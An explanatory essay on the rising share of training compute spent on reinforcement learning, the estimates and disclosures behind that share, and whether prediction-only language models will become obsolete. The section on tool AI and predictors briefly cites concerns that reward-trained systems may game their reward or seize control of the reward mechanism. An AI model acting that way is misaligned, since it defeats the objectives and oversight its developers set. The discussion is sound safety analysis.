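# Rising reinforcement-learning share of training compute and the obsolescence of non-RL models

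## What a non-RL model is, and the argument that it will become obsolete

A non-RL model is a large language model trained only to predict or imitate text, without reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model produces outputs, a program or a judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to score higher. RL is now a standard part of building chatbots, coding assistants and reasoning models, and developers devote a growing share of their computing budgets to it. Some safety researchers would still use non-RL models for scientific research, forecasting and high-stakes advice, because they think a system that only predicts is less likely to pursue goals of its own. The usual reply is that such models will soon be obsolete. The strength of that reply depends on what each stage of training contributes and on what "obsolete" means.

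### From raw text to a reasoning model

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the weights in stages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes these stages in enough detail to serve as an example.

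In pretraining, a network predicts the next token in ordinary text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more likely. Microsoft's team did this over 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, with code making up more than half. The resulting network can continue almost any document plausibly but has no settled way of answering a question.

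Developers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.3 is one FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Microsoft's model uses about 35 billion parameters for any one token, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each of the 8,192 chips could in theory do 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second but reached about a fifth of that in practice, so the run would take about eighteen days without interruptions.

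The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and later training can start from it more than once. For example, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, started separate RL runs from small chess-playing language models at eight to eleven different amounts of pretraining.

Mid-training is still next-token prediction, but on selected data. Microsoft's team trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus, now 35% science and mathematics and 55% code, and increased the amount of text it can take in at once from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000. The result is the base model, or base checkpoint. Developers already shape this predictive stage around the RL that follows it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the purpose of mid-training as preparing the model for RL,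 and cites an experiment in which the same RL recipe greatly improved Qwen models, whose mid-training included a lot of worked reasoning, but failed on Llama models, whose mid-training did not. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names four coding models whose developers put hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic data (material about carrying out tasks in many steps) into this stage.

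Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers to prompts, so that it replies in the expected form. It still uses no reward. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a fully open family of models, describes SFT on synthetic examples with long "thinking traces", the written-out reasoning that precedes an answer.

RL from human feedback is the first training stage to use rewards. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The resulting assistant answers in the manner its raters preferred. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) calls RL from human feedback a standard step after pretraining.

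RL with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and code generation as typical uses. In the chess experiments the model earned 1 if every move of its solution was correct and 0 otherwise. Both Shen and colleagues and Microsoft AI used versions of an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one problem and grades each against the others:

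advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no training signal, and Microsoft's team discards problems near either extreme. Training produces a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers and may use tools in the process.

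These stages don't always follow the textbook order. Microsoft's team went straight from the base checkpoint to RL, made three specialists (one for science and competitive coding, one for software engineering, and one for helpfulness and safety), merged them by SFT on their outputs, and finished with another short round of RL.

Researchers often compare models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves 40 of 100 problems with one answer each and 70 with sixteen answers each, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@16 is 70%. The difference is roughly the share of problems the model can solve but does not solve reliably.

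### Strict and loose cases

A non-RL model is one whose developer has never updated the model's own weights on a reward signal. A model stays non-RL through pretraining, mid-training and SFT, but either kind of RL changes that. Direct preference optimisation, which Ettinger and colleagues used between SFT and RL, is harder to classify because the model learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, with no sampling and no separate score. But the pairs contain the same judgement that a reward model would, so anyone worried about training towards approval should probably count it as reward training.

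A stricter definition also excludes models trained on text that RL-trained models wrote. The base model under MAI-Thinking-1 comes close to meeting it. Microsoft AI added no model-written data in pretraining or mid-training and tried to filter AI-generated pages out of its sources. The filter may have missed some, because the web pages run to September 2025, years after chatbot-written text began to spread online.

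Many base models meet only the looser definition. The Olmo 3 mid-training mix deliberately includes instructions and thinking traces. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80% of it synthetic, with a large block of reasoning traces designed with later RL in mind. Microsoft's team went further when restarting crashed runs. They took a mid-trained checkpoint and trained it, by imitation alone, on about a million traces from a model that had been through RL, and the copy matched its teacher's performance. Until RL resumes, that copy is a non-RL model under the loose definition, though nearly everything that distinguishes it from the base checkpoint came from RL. People who disagree about whether non-RL models can reason may therefore have different models in mind.

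### Why keep a model that only predicts

The idea predates capable language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with AI risk, Holden Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky described two sets of instructions, both of which start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An "agent" then takes that action, while a "tool" reports it, along with the reasoning and the alternatives, to a person who decides what to do. He thought a very capable system in tool mode could be extremely useful and far safer. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, a response from the Institute's side, classed the proposal as a planning "Oracle", a category from which Karnofsky had explicitly tried to distinguish it.

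Karnofsky's distinction concerns what software does with its answer, not how it was trained, so one could run an RL-trained model as a tool in his sense. The link to training came later. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what a camera pointed at the world would record, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. A user conditions the predictor on an observation, such as a capable researcher starting a project, and reads what it predicts will come next. Their safety argument rests on the simplicity of the goal. They think prediction is the easiest objective for inner alignment, which means getting a model to actually pursue the objective it was trained on. They were unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after RL from human feedback.

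The same work gives a reason to care about the stricter definition. One problem it treats as potentially fatal is that a predictor may end up predicting the output of other AI systems when its users want it to predict humans, perhaps without their knowing. A base model whose training data includes a trillion tokens of machine-written reasoning has been trained extensively to predict AI output.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a "Scientist AI", with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions with probabilities. They foresee it helping researchers, serving as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before an agent acts, and providing a safer way to build stronger AI. They object to reward training because developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so an able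 system may satisfy the letter of a reward or seize control of the reward mechanism. They also distrust imitation of humans, because people deceive and look after themselves. An ordinary base model is therefore not a Scientist AI, and evidence about whether one is competitive applies only partly to the other.

### The argument for obsolescence

Karnofsky had already met an early form of the objection: people racing for power will build agents whatever the risk. He answered that such people would ignore any other safety theory as well. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the case in a stronger form. It claims that RL-trained agents beat tools at acting and also at learning and inference, because a system that can choose its data, its computations and its experiments gets more out of each. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it never does worse than a tool. Applied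 to today's models, the argument runs:

1. Developers spend a rising share of training compute on RL.
2. RL gives models abilities that training on prediction alone does not.
3. A non-RL model therefore lags further and further behind the best.
4. People with high-stakes problems want the strongest model available.
5. So no developer will keep a non-RL tier, that is, a non-RL model which stays current and on offer beside the RL-trained ones.

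The shift of training compute toward RL is the least disputed part of the argument. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) dates the era of growth through pretraining to 2018–2023 and describes a large shift to RL afterwards. The chess experiments support the idea that this shift is worthwhile, since the best share of a fixed compute budget to give RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for one small model. But this result may not carry over to most questions people would ask an adviser, which lack the perfect answer keys of chess puzzles.

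Researchers disagree about what RL adds, and Shen and colleagues describe three positions. Some researchers find that base models equal or beat their RL-trained versions at pass@k when k is large, which suggests that RL sharpens existing abilities. Others find that RL combines old skills into new ones, and a third group sees both effects. Shen and colleagues' own results are mixed. RL raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely when they had been almost absent, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. If RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, a user who can check answers loses little by sampling a base model many times, but this doesn't help a user who wants a forecast of next year's events, which can't be checked yet.

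Hubinger and colleagues conceded a related weakness before reasoning models existed. A predictor that imitates human thinking will break a problem down in a way that suits humans, which may be a poor way for a machine to use its own chain of thought. They called this a serious problem, and it is the kind that RL on long chains of thought can correct.

The premise that the lag grows is partly true by definition. A model's lag is the time since the best available model was at its level, so as long as the best keeps improving, any model that its developer stops updating falls another month behind every month, whether or not it was trained with RL. The premise is therefore informative only for a line of non-RL models that a developer keeps updating. Such a line shares every advance in pretraining with RL-trained models, but these advances may still widen the gap, because better base models may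 gain more from RL. In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining also improved faster under RL, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

More RL training may not widen the gap between RL and non-RL models in every subject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay estimates that pretraining offers a model around 3 bits of information per token, while RL offers less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on long chains of reasoning and perhaps less than one per million on the longest tasks. Its author guesses that RL produces great depth in the subjects developers choose to train on and little breadth beyond them. If so, a non-RL model could be far behind at software engineering but only slightly behind at judging whether a ceasefire will last. The essay also warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn,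 and that much of what pretraining teaches is worthless to a user.

The last two steps concern people and firms, and no training experiment can settle them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, so improving the algorithm can never make decisions more than twice as fast. On this view, any such handicap is a competitive disadvantage in markets and in war. The argument is persuasive where speed decides the outcome, but much less so for a ministry that wants advice it can trust. Replying that an agent can always refrain from acting does not help there, because the ministry is unsure whether it would.

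### Three meanings of "obsolete"

A model may be obsolete in the relative sense that it is behind the best model, which is true of every model on the market except one. The premises about compute, ability and lag support only this sense of obsolescence.

A predictor may also be too weak for the task Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, which was to help align the next generation of systems. They set a ceiling at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years, and hoped that this would be enough. They never claimed that predictors would keep pace with agents indefinitely. A predictor's usefulness for this task therefore depends on how close it comes to that ceiling, not on how far it trails the frontier.

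A non-RL model may also be impossible to obtain. Ettinger and colleagues compare their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with Qwen 3 32B, a close rival from Alibaba, and note that Alibaba has not released a base model for it. Alibaba presumably had a base checkpoint, since RL has to start from one, but nobody outside the company can use it. A checkpoint can be unavailable in this way even if it is not weak or far behind other models.

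## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

The argument that non-RL models are becoming obsolete starts from a rising RL share, the fraction of a model's total training compute used for reinforcement learning. Few developers publish this share. More often, they publish a ratio between two of their models, a number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), or a percentage that combines RL with other work. Outsiders have used some of these figures to estimate the RL share. The estimates range from under 0.01% to possibly well over half, and they tend to rise over time, partly because developers count different things.

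### Disclosures and estimates since 2024

When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3, four months after o1, it presented a chart of scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against training compute. The chart showed o3 with ten times the compute of o1, but the presenters didn't say which compute they meant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, argued in 2025 that the chart almost certainly measures RL alone. An early version of o1 appears on it with 10,000 times less compute than o3 and a score of about 25%, which a model with so little total training could not plausibly reach. The chart therefore indicates that RL compute grew tenfold in about four months, but RL's share of training compute can't be calculated from it because OpenAI gave no absolute figure for either model.

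DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about the training of its R1 model for outsiders to estimate how much compute RL used. Ege Erdil estimated for Epoch AI that the RL stage took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. RL therefore used about 20% as much compute as pretraining, or about 17% of the two stages combined. R1 and o1 had similar benchmark scores, so R1 is a rough guide to o1, although o1 is probably the larger model.

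Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI equates hundreds of millions of dollars with more than 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest complete training runs at the time.

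Two other reasoning models from 2025 had much smaller RL stages. Nvidia reported 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the Llama model that Nvidia started from. For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft ran 90 RL updates, each using eight attempts at each of 64 problems. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute.

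By the end of 2025, developers had begun to publicize how much they spent on post-training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget above 10% of the pretraining cost, and attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to too little spending on post-training. Two months later, Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and trains its own coding models, claimed a much larger share. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining that model had. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives a figure of 85% for "additional training and RL" in Composer 2.5, released two models later.

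| Date | Model | Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | OpenAI o1 to o3 | Tenfold rise, no share | Probably RL alone | Developer's chart, interpreted by Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% of pretraining (share about 17%); about $1 million | RL alone | Outside estimate, Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Share about 0.4% | RL alone | Outside estimate from the developer's GPU-hours, Epoch AI |
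| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Share under 0.01% | RL alone | Outside estimate from the developer's settings, Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Above 10% of pretraining cost (above 9% of the two together) | All post-training | Developer's statement, *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Above 100% of the base's pretraining (above 50% of the two together) | All post-training | Developer's statement, Cursor |
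| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 85% of compute | Continued pretraining and RL | Developer's statement, Cursor |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 4,864 chips in the largest RL job, no share | RL hardware | Developer's statement, Microsoft AI |

The two Composer announcements also allow a guess at Composer 1's RL share. If post-training for Composer 1.5 was nearly all RL and used only slightly more compute than the base model's pretraining, Composer 1, with a twentieth of the RL, would have had an RL share of about 5%. Cursor would then have raised that share to more than half in "a few months". If post-training exceeded pretraining by a wide margin, Composer 1's share was higher.

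### Why the figures are hard to compare

Composer 2.5's 85%, the largest figure in the table, may include compute that did not go to RL. Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the other 15% is presumably Moonshot's pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the previous version from the same base. Cursor first continued next-token training on a mix of data dominated by code, mostly in sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and ran a short stage of SFT before starting RL. If Cursor repeated this recipe for Composer 2.5, some of the 85% went to training that a non-RL model could also have. Cursor has not said how much. RL's share of the total would be about 64% if next-token training took a quarter of the added compute, and about 43% if it took half.

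The post-training figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 covers several kinds of work too. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model with RL for each of several domains, including mathematics, programming and search. It used these specialists to write training examples for the final model, then trained that model with RL for thousands of steps. Most of this work is RL or depends directly on it, so counting the whole figure as RL probably introduces little error. The ambiguity of "pre-training cost" is a bigger problem. DeepSeek started from an existing checkpoint and trained it on another 944 billion tokens, so the phrase could mean the original pretraining, the extra training or both.

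RL's share of training compute also depends on how much compute went into pretraining the base model. R1's RL stage used about four times as much compute as Llama-Nemotron Ultra's, but its share was about 45 times larger because Nvidia started from a model that had taken thirteen times as much compute to pretrain. R1's RL compute would be 0.6% of a 10^26 FLOP run. A company that starts from another developer's base model can report a very high share without spending more on RL than its rivals, since it does no pretraining of its own and can put its whole budget into later stages.

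A small share can understate how much a model's performance depends on RL. Before their RL stages, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning learned by imitating worked solutions, many of them generated by other reasoning models (R1 for Nvidia, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft). Neither total includes the compute used to train those other models. A share of 0.01% therefore shows only that the developer ran little RL in-house, not that the model could have reached the same level with almost no RL.

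The unit matters as well. Pretraining reads text that already exists, but an RL run has to generate its own before it can learn from it, and generation keeps chips less busy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. They assume 15–35% for pretraining and SFT and 5–20% for RL, though their appendix uses 1–10% for RL. At 5–20% utilisation, using the type of chip they assume at $2 per chip-hour, R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP would cost between $1.7 million and $6.7 million, compared with Erdil's figure of $1 million. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million. An RL share of 17% in FLOP could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to a half in dollars, so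 a developer can choose to report whichever measure makes it look better.

RL looks larger again when measured by chip counts. In the biggest RL job behind MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI had 4,096 chips generating attempts and only 768 updating the weights. Many of the generated attempts were never used in an update. The software first made 16 attempts at each problem and dropped the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. For the remaining problems, it generated the full group of 128, which had to pass a similar filter. When a developer publishes only the number of tokens the model learned from, an outsider's estimate based on that number will leave out the discarded work.

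Microsoft AI doesn't report its total RL compute in FLOP or how long the RL runs lasted, but its pretraining figures allow a comparison. Interruptions and slowdowns took up 51 hours, or 10% of pretraining time, so pretraining lasted about 510 hours on 8,192 chips, or 4.2 million chip-hours. The largest RL job would have needed about 36 days to use that many chip-hours. Runs of several weeks are quite conceivable for a team that trained three specialists over thousands of steps, so RL may have used about as many chip-hours as pretraining but far fewer FLOP.

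### The cost of experiments

None of these shares includes the experiments that come before a final training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on the final runs of released models, including both pretraining and post-training, with those companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The rest of the total goes to trial runs, generating synthetic data and unreleased models.

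| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their January 2026 stock-market listing documents, while the OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Uncertainty is wide, especially for MiniMax, where a single video model makes up about 40% of the estimated training compute. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, though this is a slight underestimate because the total still includes spending on video research.

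If a laboratory's final run uses 10% of its R&D compute and RL is 30% of that run, the RL that shaped the released model uses 3% of the budget. The 90% spent outside the final run may well include a large share of RL, but outsiders cannot see how that work is divided between prediction and reward. Epoch AI notes that a developer might need many parallel experiments to find out which problems and reward models work, so the total compute needed to develop a reasoning model could far exceed that of its main RL run. If a laboratory's researchers spend most of their experiments on improving rewards, the prediction-only training methods that non-RL models depend on will improve more slowly, whatever the split in the final run.

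### Epoch's forecast of convergence

In 2025, RL stages used little compute compared with whole training runs, but their compute was growing much faster. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a press account of Epoch AI's analysis, puts a typical RL stage at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP and the complete training run for Grok 3, one of the largest, at more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch considered what would happen if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months while total training compute grew fourfold a year.

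Take RL at 10^24 FLOP, growing tenfold every four months, and total runs at 10^26. In powers of ten, RL grows by 1/4 = 0.25 a month and total compute by log10(4)/12 = 0.05. The gap is a factor of a hundred, or two powers of ten, so:

months to close the gap = 2 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 10

Both lines would then be at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But RL growth has to slow before then, because the total includes RL and a reasoning model still needs some pretraining. On these assumptions, the RL share rises from 1% at the start to 6% after four months and 40% after eight, and passes 50% about two weeks later. After that, RL compute can grow only slightly faster than the total. Epoch AI expected this to happen by 2026, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

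The result isn't very sensitive to the starting point. If RL starts at R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the gap closes in eleven months. The growth rate matters far more. If RL compute grows tenfold every three months, the hundredfold gap closes in seven months. At tenfold every five months, it takes just over thirteen months, and at tenfold every year, it takes five years. The weakest part of the forecast is the fast rate, which is based on a single observation, the step from o1 to o3.

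Epoch AI named a shortage of suitable problems as one reason growth might stall, and later reports show how much work it takes to find them. Microsoft AI began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub, of which about 4.87 million were linked to a described issue and met its other conditions. Of those, 265,617 became coding tasks that a program could grade reliably. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so to make ten times as many RL attempts, it needs either ten times as many tasks or more attempts at each. Developers can partly relieve the shortage by having models write new tasks. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts this way for V3.2, and Microsoft reused coding environments that had failed its quality checks. Longer tasks also use more compute without requiring more problems, since each attempt produces more text.

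### What has happened since

DeepSeek's RL compute did not grow at the forecast pace of tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would have grown by a factor of about 560 in the eleven months between R1 and V3.2, from 6 × 10^23 FLOP to more than 3 × 10^26, a hundred times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3's original pretraining. DeepSeek would probably not have described that amount as "exceeding 10%". DeepSeek has less access to chips than its American rivals, so its case doesn't rule out much faster growth elsewhere.

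Cursor's announcements are the best evidence for fast growth. A twentyfold increase in a few months is at least as steep as the step from o1 to o3, and according to Cursor, post-training compute overtook pretraining compute in February 2026, roughly when Epoch AI's forecast had RL catching up. But Cursor's model specialises in coding, where tests make rewards easy to generate. Epoch AI's forecast also concerned the largest training runs in the industry, and a post-training stage can use more compute than its base model's pretraining while using far less than those runs.

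Cursor's next model may be more informative. The company says it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That total must include pretraining, so the RL share could fall well below Composer 2.5's even if the amount of RL grows several times over.

Pretraining has also kept growing elsewhere. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 104 billion parameters for each token, against 32 billion for Kimi K2.5, so each token of pretraining takes more than three times as much compute. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the developers reasoned that open models had been improving mainly through more sophisticated RL while their size stayed near a trillion parameters, and that this approach would eventually reach a limit. A larger model also needs more compute for every token of RL, so its size alone doesn't show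 how compute was split between pretraining and RL. The summary of the Kimi K3 report mentions RL on general, agentic and coding tasks but gives no compute figure for it. The newsletter codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, puts the number of sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which the model practises tasks) at 51 million. That is clearly a large operation, but the number can't be converted into FLOP without the length of each session.

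Outsiders can only infer how the leading closed laboratories split their training compute. OpenAI's chart compares one RL stage with another, and Amodei's remarks describe the industry's intentions. Denain and Wu noted in March 2026 that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would reveal more. DeepSeek's complaint that open models get too little post-training suggests that its engineers believe closed rivals spend more, but they have no access to those rivals' accounts either. In the chess experiments, the best RL share rose with the budget, which gives laboratories a reason to raise their RL share but doesn't show how far they have done so.

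Even if RL took a high share of training compute, a non-RL model would be only moderately behind in raw compute. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and half of it goes to RL, a laboratory's pretraining compute today equals its total training compute six months ago. The delay is about sixteen months if 85% goes to RL, and under two months at R1's 17%. If the share stays constant, so does the delay, because pretraining compute then grows as fast as the total. This calculation treats a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining as equally valuable, but developers who move compute from one to the other evidently think their marginal values differ.

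## What additional reinforcement learning compute buys

How far non-RL models fall behind depends partly on how soon the gains from RL level off and how much those gains depend on the pretrained model. Experiments in mathematics and chess suggest that the gains for a given model and set of problems reach a ceiling, and that better pretrained models have higher ceilings. These experiments all used far less compute than training a leading model does.

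### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how a model's score changes as RL continues. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of those 16 times. The average share of correct attempts, or pass rate, followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

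R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute. A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

The team combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its standard form had a fitted ceiling of 0.610, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. With m times the midpoint compute, the model has achieved a fraction 1 / (1 + m^−B) of its possible gain. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the model starts with a pass rate of 30%.

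| RL compute | GPU-hours | Share of possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × midpoint | 2,542 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 10 × midpoint | 25,420 | 98.8% | 60.6% |
| 100 × midpoint | 254,200 | 99.99% | 61.0% |

The last 229,000 GPU-hours would add less than half a percentage point. A flatter curve levels off later. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, the curve's steepness, B, was 1.09 for the coding problems, so the model would have 92% of its possible gain at ten times the midpoint compute and 99% at a hundred times.

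The curve also predicted results the team had not yet seen. For their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and it closely matched the rest. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same early data. It implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, while scores were levelling off near 65%.

The ceiling depends on the training setup as well as on RL itself. Increasing the limit on the length of each attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but also moved the midpoint out to 11,272 GPU-hours. Larger batches (more attempts per update) had much the same effect. In both cases the setting with the higher ceiling looked worse early in training, so a developer who judged by short runs would have picked the wrong one. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely also raised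 the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, in an earlier recipe.

The highest ceiling, 0.71, came from Llama 4 Scout, a larger pretrained model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But if the fitted ceilings are right, extra RL on the smaller model could not have closed the gap.

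A developer who reaches a ceiling can therefore start a new curve by allowing longer answers or using a better base model. Finding new problems would probably work too, since the formula assumes fixed training data. Spending on RL could keep producing gains for years through a succession of such curves. The formula describes performance on problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. AIME scores rose along with performance on those problems, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the gains carry over to other kinds of task, and their results provide no evidence about advice or forecasting.

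### How pretraining changes the gains from RL

Measuring the effect of pretraining requires varying it and running RL from each resulting model. This was practical for Shen and colleagues because their models played chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of games people had played online. The models' 81-token vocabulary encoded moves, so they also reasoned in moves. After SFT, a model would write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing one. The team then ran RL on puzzles, starting from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with four model sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters.

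They summarised the results in a joint law for pretraining and RL:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the RL compute in FLOP. The score is pass@1 on puzzles of medium to high difficulty. At C = 10^20 the last term is zero, so f(L) is the score after 10^20 FLOP of RL. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The law approximates the middle of an S-curve with a straight line, so it sets no upper limit on the score and would fail if extended far enough.

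The fitted form of f is 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L). Shen and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores before RL, 14.62 × 10^(−4.30 L). Together, these allow a comparison between two models that differ only slightly in how well they predict:

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10^20 FLOP of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

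The better predictor's lead grows from 4 points to 10 during RL. It also keeps gaining faster, since each further tenfold increase in RL compute adds 1.6 to 1.9 points more for a model with ten times as much pretraining data than for one with less. Model size affects this rate of gain less than pretraining data does.

A long RL stage made differences in pretraining clearer in these experiments. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the fitted score strengthened from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained for long enough to estimate their ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with more pretraining.

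Shen and colleagues also used the joint law, combined with a formula for pretraining loss, to estimate the best way to split a compute budget. They searched hundreds of possible splits at each of 260 budgets. The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does, which still left most of the compute for pretraining. The exact share matters little, because a range of splits gave scores within half a point of the best, but the whole range moved upwards as budgets grew.

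Extending this trend to the leading models is risky. When the team predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs using only the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 points, about three times the error for the other sizes. Their largest pretraining run used 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP and their RL runs reached about 10^20, while the complete training run for Grok 3 used more than 10^26, about a million times as much. We therefore can't tell from a 28% share in a small chess model whether a laboratory should spend 30% or 80% of its training compute on RL.

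### Reliability and rare moves

The joint law covers only pass@1. RL did little for pass@16 in the larger chess models, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more. In these models, RL mainly made the first answer more likely to be right, while pretraining did more to increase the number of puzzles they could solve at all.

There were exceptions on hard puzzles. Shen and colleagues estimated each model's move probabilities by averaging over 128 samples of its reasoning. They counted a "tail discovery" when RL raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. As puzzles got harder, tail discoveries became more common, but so did cases where RL strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. They also found that sharpening all the probabilities by the same amount explained only part of the change.

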